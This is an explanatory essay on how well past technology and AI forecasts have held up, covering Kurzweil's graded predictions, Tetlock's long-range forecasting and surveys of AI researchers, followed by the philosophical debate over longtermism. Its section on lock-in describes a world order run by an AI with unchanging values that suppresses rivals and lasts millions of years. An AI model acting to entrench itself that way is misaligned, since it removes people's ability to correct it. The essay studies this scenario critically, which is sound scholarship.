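Stuart Armstrong, who wrote with Sandberg about launching probes to other galaxies, organised an independent grading. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers on Youtopia, a website that awarded points for good works, also graded the statements separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the grading with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions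 for 2019?* gives the percentages for that round.

| Grader | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The table supports the comment on self-assessment. It is harder to judge whether he is an acceptable prognosticator, because nobody knows how well a sensible engineer would have answered the same questions in 1999. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance, but a reader who asked what the chance rate was was told that there was no decent way to establish one.

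The difficulty of the predictions also varies widely. Kurzweil expected intelligent roads to be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads to remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only significant part of the forecast was wrong. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told graders to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have earned full marks. The volunteers gave their highest score for 2019 to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of distant people.

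A commenter on the first grading noticed that Kurzweil did fairly well on software but expected far too much of hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation by phone became ordinary shortly before 2019, but chips made of carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon. In a 2001 essay he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. American life expectancy has risen by about two years in total since then. The errors about hardware and biology are a problem for his account of the far future, which depends on molecular machines and enormous construction projects at least as much as on software.

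Kurzweil's defenders suggest that he is right about what will happen but expects it too early. If he is consistently about ten years early, his 2045 date for the singularity becomes 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, that date, which he set in 2005, becomes 2085. The gradings so far can't distinguish these possibilities, but someone could test them by grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029 and 2039. It seems more likely, though, that some predictions are late and others are wrong.

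### The sceptics' record

Sceptics publish fewer lists of dated predictions, so their mistakes are harder to count, but they have made some large ones. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who also fitted an S-curve to the milestones of history, used one to forecast that the share of people online would level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini (2025) put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising in *Making AI Inevitable*. Modis had described his forecast as notional, but the error shows that an S-curve can mislead as badly as an exponential.

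Both optimists and sceptics made errors about early AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field. The Dartmouth organisers hoped that a small group could make a significant advance on problems such as language and self-improvement in one summer. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would stall, and they largely did. He was also scornful about computer chess, but lost to a chess program in 1967.

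Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, guessed in 1979 that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, did so in 1997.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, grades his own forecasts in public. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews each year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023), he explains that he gave them labels such as "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. The practice is admirable, but the scoring favours caution. A prediction of "no earlier than 2019" became correct once 2018 ended without the event, whether the event then happened in 2019 or never. A forecaster who predicted "no earlier than 2040" for everything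 could therefore go years without being marked wrong.

Recent forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records on short-range questions. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute has since said that the median expert on its current panel is also underestimating progress.

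The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. When the group graded the scenario's first year, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. That is fairly accurate for a scenario that many readers thought absurd. But the first year was easier to predict than later ones, because the scenario depends on a later acceleration that can't be confirmed from 2025 test scores.

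### Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off for forecasters to be held to account soon. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', but they later agreed that a spreadsheet error had produced that result, so it remains unclear whether expertise helps with these predictions.

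They kept these dates separate from what they called plans, which are claims that a particular method, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it, would work if somebody carried it out. Much of the far-future literature consists of such plans, which makes it difficult to score, because a plan with no date can't fail by being late.

Forecasts from surveys of researchers are also unstable. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier the date had been 2060. Grace's team also asked other respondents in the 2023 survey when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their date was 2116. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had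 no settled view.

### Tests over ten years or more

Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead to learn how far such forecasts can be trusted. He found very little useful evidence. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Even for the best-known forecasting exercises, he found no sign that the people who ran them had ever checked the results.

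Muehlhauser found few fair comparisons. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts had done worse than random guesses, but he did not find their model of a random guess convincing. It is hard to say what a random guess about the future of robotics would be.

Holden Karnofsky commissioned another assessment of past forecasts from Arb Research, a consultancy. He explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted people who had thought seriously about something like AI but had not become famous for being right. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and Arb scored the predictions in their non-fiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

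Asimov made some of the best long-range forecasts. In 1964 he predicted that people would see their callers on a screen and use the same screen to study documents and read books. His success shows that a thoughtful person can sometimes describe technology fifty years ahead. But he was predicting how people much like him would communicate, so it is only weak evidence that anyone can predict the motives of a superintelligence.

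The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best data on forecasts that look more than ten years ahead. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988, and 34 in 1997, to estimate how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

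They mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

| Subject | Questions with a change within 25 years | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
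|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly beat non-specialists at forecasting nuclear weapons developments. They had no advantage on borders, though both groups did better than a rule that gave every case the true average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Long-range forecasting is therefore not always worthless.

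The result is small, however. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". The five nuclear changes come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists. The forecasters worked quickly, on a scale with no option between zero and 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero.

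Accuracy also fell with the length of the forecast. The average score worsened by about 0.002 for each additional year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. If those rates held, a non-specialist forecasting about 110 years ahead on nuclear weapons, or 44 years ahead on borders, would do no better than someone who always answered 50 per cent. This extrapolation is crude, because there is no particular reason to expect the rates to stay constant.

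In his earlier work, Tetlock found that people who explain most things with one big idea tend to forecast worse than people who combine several. Kurzweil applies one big idea, his law of accelerating returns, to nearly everything.

### Why experts do not converge

Fisher and Severini argue that graded forecasts mostly haven't brought experts closer together because the disagreement isn't really about technology. They divide the participants into sceptics and "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly. They trace the dispute to three questions. Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and how would we know? How far back should we look for trends, and how far ahead should we extend them? Do innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up?

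The future could bring stagnation, steady progress or a singularity, depending on bottlenecks, much as returns to better AI below, at or above one would lead to these three outcomes respectively. All three are compatible with a great deal of past progress, and Kurzweil has said that he and Modis differ only over how long the S-curves will take to level off.

Forecasters use such different time spans that their forecasts can't be compared. Kurzweil starts his trend at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest effects from AI, limited his estimate to ten years because he distrusted anything longer. Belief in a law of history is much older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and wrote in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

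Fisher and Severini suspect that expert surveys hide these assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys instead of Kurzweil's curves, but about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. People who think the subject is nonsense seldom attend such conferences or fill in the questionnaire.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports their view. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much after weeks of discussion. The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they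 found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world would change, rather than whether AI was dangerous.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of their questions is open to scientific proof. Economists have begun to estimate whether AI research is overcoming its bottlenecks, and Modis's figure of 72 per cent, which expressed a view of history, turned out to be wrong. Evidence can settle a dispute about the next decade of a trend, but it is much less able to settle what happens after that, so people rely on their view of how history works.

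Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Chip companies used Moore's law as a planning target for decades, which helped make it true. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments may race to build human-level AI because they believe someone is bound to build it. If any of these efforts succeed, the people who called it inevitable will score well as forecasters, partly because others acted on what they said.

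### The year one million

The longest horizon Tetlock scored is 25 years. The year one million is about 40,000 times as far away, and no study can show that anyone has skill at forecasting that far ahead.

The difficulty is especially clear for claims that something will last, because small risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent yearly risk, which becomes 63 per cent over a century. For a set of institutions to have an even chance of surviving to the year one million, the yearly chance of collapse has to average less than about seven in ten million. Tetlock's 42 nuclear questions cover 1,050 years in total, if one counts each country's 25 years separately. Even if nothing had changed in that time, we could conclude only, by the rule that astronomers use for empty searches, that the yearly chance of change was probably below 3 in 1,050, or about 0.3 per cent.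 That limit is some four thousand times higher than the average needed for an even chance of reaching the year one million. At a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, an institution would have about a one in seventeen chance of lasting even a thousand years.

Kurzweil's poor scores are a good reason to distrust his date of 2045, but they are not evidence that nobody will ever settle the galaxy, because he could be wrong about every date and still be right about what physics permits. Even a score of 86 per cent from independent graders would not have shown that he knew what minds would want in the year one million.

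Some statements about the year one million are still reasonable because they depend on physical limits. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so unless physicists are badly wrong about the speed of light, no probe from Earth will have arrived there by then. Whether anyone will have launched one depends on what people or machines choose to do, and the record of past forecasts gives no basis for putting a probability on that.

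## The moral argument for very long horizons

Some philosophers argue that even a small chance of settling the galaxy should affect what we do now, because so many people might live there. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral consideration in present decisions, and strong longtermism is the view that they are the main one. The strong version gives singularitarians a moral reason to treat superintelligence as urgent, since mistakes made this century could affect nearly everyone who ever lives.

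### The case from Parfit to Greaves and MacAskill

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Thorstad explains in *High Risk, Low Reward* that the survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and probably would. With today's population, the second war would kill only about 80 million more people than the first, but it would also prevent all future lives.

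Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, should put reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably bad) ahead of settling space quickly. He calculated that each century of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay loses only a small share of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

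In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom makes the same point without assuming space travel. If a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

Bostrom's figure is an expected value, which is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a one in a hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives, even though it will probably save nobody.

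The general argument for strong longtermism has three premises:

1. The future may contain a vast number of people.
2. Their lives matter as much as ours, whenever they are lived.
3. Something we can do now would predictably make their future better, or make it more likely that they exist.

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley begin with the first two, which they say push us towards strong longtermism. The third is harder to defend.

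The most detailed defence is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They compare several ways of reducing existential risk with buying bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that ten billion people live on Earth each century for a million years, with no settlement of space and no digital minds. The middle one, 10¹⁸, assumes a one in a billion chance that biological people fill the solar system. The highest is 10²⁴, which Greaves and MacAskill think is the minimum for any reasonable estimate.

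| What $100 pays for | Lives gained if 10²⁴ people are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three are vastly better than bednets if there will be 10²⁴ future people, but if there will be only 10¹⁴, just the work on superintelligence is better, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. For superintelligence, Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of catastrophe within a century is at least 0.1 per cent and that spending a billion dollars would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence of how cost-effective this work is. A reader who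 distrusts both the largest estimates of the future population and the figures for AI could accept every step of the reasoning and still choose to fund bednets.

### Do later lives count equally?

Economists often discount future benefits, partly because people usually prefer good things sooner. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, one life today counts as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. They reject it, as do nearly all moral philosophers, but only 38 per cent of the specialist economists in one survey did. The philosophers seem right. If someone buries toxic waste that will poison a child, it is hard to see why the harm should matter less because the child is born in the year 3000.

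It is less clear whether the absence of future people is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but people who never exist don't miss anything. Someone who holds this view can reject both Parfit's judgement about the two wars and Bostrom's argument from the large number of possible future people.

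Greaves and MacAskill reply that some actions would change how well future people live without much changing how many there are. They imagine an authoritarian government using superintelligence to take over the world and then settling the stars. If enormous numbers of people will live either way, a person-affecting view gives much less reason to be indifferent to whether they are free. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from preventing extinction to influencing values and governments, and that influence may not last, whereas extinction is clearly permanent.

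### How long an effect has to last

An action matters to the far future only if its effect survives until then. Suppose it produces an extra value v every year while the effect lasts, and there is a yearly chance r that something ends it. The chance that the effect has lasted t years is e^(−rt), so the expected total is:

v ∫ e^(−rt) dt = v/r

If r is one in a thousand, the total is worth 1,000 years of the effect. About one part in 22,000 of that total comes after the first 10,000 years, so looking a billion years ahead instead of 10,000 adds almost nothing.

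The result changes if civilisation expands. Settlers who spread in every direction at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. If the stars are evenly spread, and value grows with the number of settled stars, then the value produced in year t is kt³ for some constant k, and the total becomes:

k ∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6k/r⁴

Making r ten times smaller now makes the total 10,000 times larger, not just ten times. But the expected value of each year still falls eventually, because e^(−rt) comes to shrink faster than t³ grows. It peaks 3/r years after settlement begins, which is only 3,000 years when r is one in a thousand. For the peak to come a billion years after settlement begins, r would have to be about three in a billion.

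In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works through a more detailed version of this calculation with numbers. He asks whether a philanthropist with $1 million should spend it on public health in poor countries or on preventing human extinction. He assumes the public health spending would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, and deliberately makes most of his other figures unfavourable to the far future.

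He starts by supposing that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it spent all its labour on doing so. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people stay on Earth and live 6 billion healthy years of life annually, each further year of survival adds:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 healthy years

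At that rate, matching the 10,000 healthy years from public health takes about 83 million years. Preventing extinction is therefore the better choice only if r is below about one in 83 million a year.

If people instead start to settle other stars in about a thousand years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light and average 300 million inhabitants per star, the threshold rises to 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400, which is much easier to meet. The table shows the expected benefit of preventing extinction as a multiple of the benefit of public health.

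| Yearly chance that the effect ends (r) | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars | Years until 99% of the benefit has arrived, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion | 1 billion |

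In these calculations, r includes good events as well as catastrophes. If humans died out, another intelligent species could later evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take our place. From then on, whether we had survived would make no difference to whether the region contained a civilisation.

Tarsney thinks 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is almost certainly far too pessimistic. If $1 million bought a one in ten billion reduction in risk, and the solar system produced a hundred times as much welfare as it does today, the threshold without interstellar settlement would rise to 0.006 a year. His thresholds show how the answer depends on the assumptions, not how safe humanity has to be.

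Greaves and MacAskill cite some evidence about r, which uses the 200,000-year history of our species to estimate that it would survive natural dangers for at least 87,000 years on average. This means a yearly risk of at most about 0.0000115. This limit easily meets the threshold for a civilisation that settles other stars but is nearly a thousand times too high for one that stays on Earth. The estimate does not cover dangers that people create, such as engineered pathogens, because our ancestors never faced them.

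The evidence for institutions is much weaker. Greaves and MacAskill mention the King's School in Canterbury, founded in 597, as a sign that charitable bodies can last. Under the rule astronomers use when a search finds nothing, one school surviving for 1,400 years suggests a yearly risk of closure below about 0.2 per cent. That limit is about fifteen times the easier of Tarsney's two thresholds, and the calculation leaves out the medieval schools that closed.

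### Lock-in as a reason for lasting effects

Preventing extinction has an unusually lasting effect because extinction is hard to reverse. Tarsney suggests that reforms to institutions or values probably have a higher r, since later generations can undo them, or make the same reforms themselves if we fail to. This would change under lock-in, a state of the world, such as a set of values or institutions, that persists for a very long time once reached. According to *What is lock-in*, the physicist Jess Riedel defines it using Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. If that decision-maker is an AI whose values never change, its values are locked in.

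*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this would become technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The paper divides the problem into preserving information, carrying out intentions and preventing disruption. The first is the easiest, because computers can store exact copies of a set of goals and repair damaged ones. AI systems could then interpret and pursue those goals without growing old or handing power to successors who disagree. An institution strong enough to dominate the world could prevent rivals from overthrowing it.

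Finnveden and colleagues also list what has made past regimes unstable, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, internal rebellion, and changes in technology or society that favour new values. A government run by AI might avoid all of these. It would have no foreign enemies if it controlled the whole world, its police and soldiers could be machines that shared its goals, and a technologically mature civilisation would have few inventions left to unsettle it. They conclude that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

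The argument about information is strong. Suppose an archive keeps ten copies of its founding values, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any century, and replaces lost copies at the end of each century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 10⁻²⁰. But extra copies don't protect against a failure that affects them all. If there is a one in a million chance per century that every copy's guardians misread the text in the same way, r is one in 100 million a year however many copies there are. Backups make r small only if the remaining failures are independent, and nobody has been able to test that over even a thousand years.

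Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had been criticised on the same point on Robin Hanson's blog. Karnofsky deserves credit for admitting this, because much of his argument depends on the claim that societies could be stable for billions of years.

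Forethought, the research group that now hosts *AGI and Lock-in*, has continued this work. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that AI-run institutions and early control of resources in space could make decisions from this century last indefinitely, so preventing extinction is not the only way to have a lasting effect.

Even if lock-in is possible, it may not happen, and people may not be able to steer it. A longtermist also needs reason to think that the outcome is still open, that particular actions would improve it, and that people now can tell which values would be good to keep for a million years. A small r also makes mistakes permanent. A European government that had locked in its values in 1700 might have preserved slavery. Preventing a bad lock-in therefore seems safer than trying to create a good one, since it leaves later generations able to correct our errors.

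### When the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also wrote the critique of the singularity hypothesis, argues that a high risk of extinction often doesn't make reducing that risk more valuable. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) gives some of the estimates he starts from: a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, nearly one in five, and a one in two chance that civilisation collapses. The estimate of nearly one in five comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and seems to be the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 workshop, which Tarsney says had 19 participants.

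Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sets out a simple model of the value of reducing such risks. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the chance of extinction is q in every century. Surviving the present century is then worth this century's v plus the expected value of all later ones:

v + v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + … = v/q

Now suppose we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, so that it falls by fq. The gain is:

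fq × v/q = fv

The risk q cancels out because a higher risk gives us more to prevent but also leaves the people we save with a shorter expected future. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20 per cent or 1 per cent. Removing it completely is worth one century. That is a great deal, but far less than the numbers in Bostrom's papers.

If each century is better than the last, a high continuing risk weakens the longtermist's case. When value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the gain becomes fv/q. Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent a century should value a given proportional reduction in risk a twentieth as much as someone who thinks it is 1 per cent.

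The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If it is 20 per cent this century and q′ in every later century, the gain from reducing this century's risk is:

0.2f × v/q′

If q′ is 1 per cent, removing all of this century's risk is worth 20 centuries. For it to be worth a million centuries, q′ has to be one in five million. A time of perils can therefore restore the astronomical numbers only if the danger falls to almost nothing. The perilous period must also end soon, since humanity would have only about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten more centuries at 20 per cent risk per century.

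People often expect the risk to fall once humanity settles other planets. Tarsney notes that this would help most against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are probably minor dangers compared with engineered diseases and hostile AI, which might spread between planets. He adds that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so future inventions may create new ones. On the other hand, humanity's survival over the next thousand years would be some evidence that the dangers aren't extreme.

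Singularitarians have a better explanation of how the time of perils could end, which is that a superintelligence with good values would protect us from everything else. They also see superintelligence as the main danger of this century. These claims are consistent, but this reply to Thorstad requires an intelligence explosion, a favourable outcome and something close to lock-in. It is a good answer for a singularitarian who already expects all three, but a much weaker one for anyone else.

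Thorstad has also criticised the calculations. According to *Summary*, an account of his paper on the "moral mathematics" of existential risk, leading models omit important quantities and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. One problem he identifies is cumulative risk. Humanity must last a billion years for Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives to exist, so reducing the chance of losing them means improving its odds of surviving every century until then. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must average below about two in a million per century. A small grant to reduce this century's risk can't bring the average that low unless something else makes the later centuries safe.

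### Whether we can tell help from harm

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of our actions. Even a trip to the shops can change when other people conceive, and so which children are born. These changes spread through later generations and might eventually include the birth of a tyrant. If the best action is the one with the best consequences, it seems that nobody can know which action is best.

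Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that this kind of uncertainty mostly cancels out. Staying at home is just as likely to lead to the birth of a tyrant, so someone who maximises expected value can ignore the possibility. But she thought cluelessness was more serious when we have particular reasons to think an action will help, other reasons to think it will do harm, and no good way to weigh them against each other.

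Research intended to make AI safe may also make it more useful, and so bring dangerous systems sooner. When Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped wanting to hasten the singularity, he still aimed to benefit the far future, but he had changed his mind about which actions would do so.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars of work on AI would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the same spending also had a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing one, nine-tenths of the benefit would disappear. At 1.1 in 100,000, the spending would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the chance of preventing or causing a catastrophe to within one in a million.

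Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to say that work on AI safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They also argue that people who don't know enough to act well could fund research until they know more, or save the money for later. These replies are sensible, but Greaves and MacAskill also compare our position with that of medieval longtermists, who might have thought that the best way to help the future was to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. More research would have helped those people only if they had recognised which questions to study. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

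This objection applies to ordinary charity too, since saving a child from malaria also changes the far future in unknown ways. It therefore undermines confidence in ranking either bednets or work on superintelligence above the other once we count effects that nobody can foresee.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the certain option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let the thousand die and save no one. Philosophers call a rule that requires such choices fanatical, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

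Abandoning expected value also causes problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a much larger prize. If each step lowers the chance by 1 per cent of its current value, it takes about 2,750 steps to go from certainty to one in a trillion. At every step, the new gamble seems better. Anyone with consistent preferences who accepts every step must prefer the last gamble to the first. To avoid this, they have to refuse a step somewhere, however large the next prize is, even though its chance is only slightly lower.

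Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities needn't be tiny when a whole society acts. People take precautions against a one in a million risk of death, about the risk a cyclist faces on a 35-mile ride. They estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI work would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is ten times larger. They accept that the reply is weaker for an individual. In one of their examples, a $10,000 donation reduces the chance by one in ten billion.

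The comparison with cycling covers only the chance of preventing a catastrophe. The enormous benefits also require humanity to spread through space and remain safe for a very long time. Tarsney sets minimum probabilities for several favourable assumptions: one in a thousand for interstellar settlement, one in a thousand for stability (an r of at most one in a million a year), and one in a million for digital minds powered by Dyson spheres. He thinks going lower would be overconfident, although an anonymous reviewer told him that the chance of some of these scenarios might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

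With those probabilities, preventing extinction does at least 160 billion times as much expected good as public health. But nearly all of that expected good depends on all three assumptions holding, which has a probability of 10⁻¹². Even if they hold, the $1 million has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction. The chance that they hold and the money prevents extinction is therefore about two in 10²⁶, roughly the chance of guessing 85 coin tosses in a row.

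Nobody can know a probability like that in any ordinary sense. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future makes a better case, because it assumes only a million more years on Earth. Tarsney likewise thinks longtermists may do better to think in thousands or millions of years than in billions or trillions.

### Giving long horizons some weight or most of it

Philosophers still disagree about how far to accept these arguments. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) collects work by supporters and critics on whether longtermism is true, how well we can predict and control the far future, and what the view would mean for ethics and political institutions. Its editors include Greaves, one of the best-known defenders of strong longtermism, and Thorstad, one of its best-known critics. The book describes longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future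 is "a key moral priority", which is weaker than saying that it outweighs everything else.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of the strong view. The standard arguments support a minimal version, which could be true even if there were only a few very good opportunities to help the far future. An expansive version would call for much larger investments in the far future. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

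The first money spent on protecting the far future can do much more good than later money. By Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate of the number of future lives, NASA's original survey of large asteroids gained about 500 million lives for every $100. Once the survey had found nearly all of the largest ones, the next $100 would gain only about 300,000. A society could therefore have had an excellent reason to pay for the first survey but much less reason to keep increasing the budget. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the far future.

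They also argue that we are morally required to put the far future first when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is fairly small. They compare this with voting or fighting in a just war, where each person's contribution makes little difference to anyone else. But they accept that these examples may differ in an important way from choosing between the near and far future, because the voter and the soldier aren't giving up a chance to save many identifiable people.

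The modest conclusion that long horizons deserve some weight survives all these objections fairly well. It requires only that future people matter and that some of our actions have lasting effects. It is also enough to justify much of what longtermists recommend. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion dollars of work on AI has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that could kill all 8 billion people now alive. That is an expected 80,000 lives saved at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets. Counting another thousand years, with ten billion people in each century, lowers the cost to about $1,000 per life. If their figures for AI are roughly right, the work is therefore worth funding even without counting people who might live in other galaxies. Counting them may only multiply the error if the figures are badly wrong.

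The strong conclusion, that long horizons dominate, requires either a very small r or successful expansion into space, as well as some way of telling which actions help and a willingness to rely on extremely small probabilities. These are all possible, but there is little evidence for any of them.

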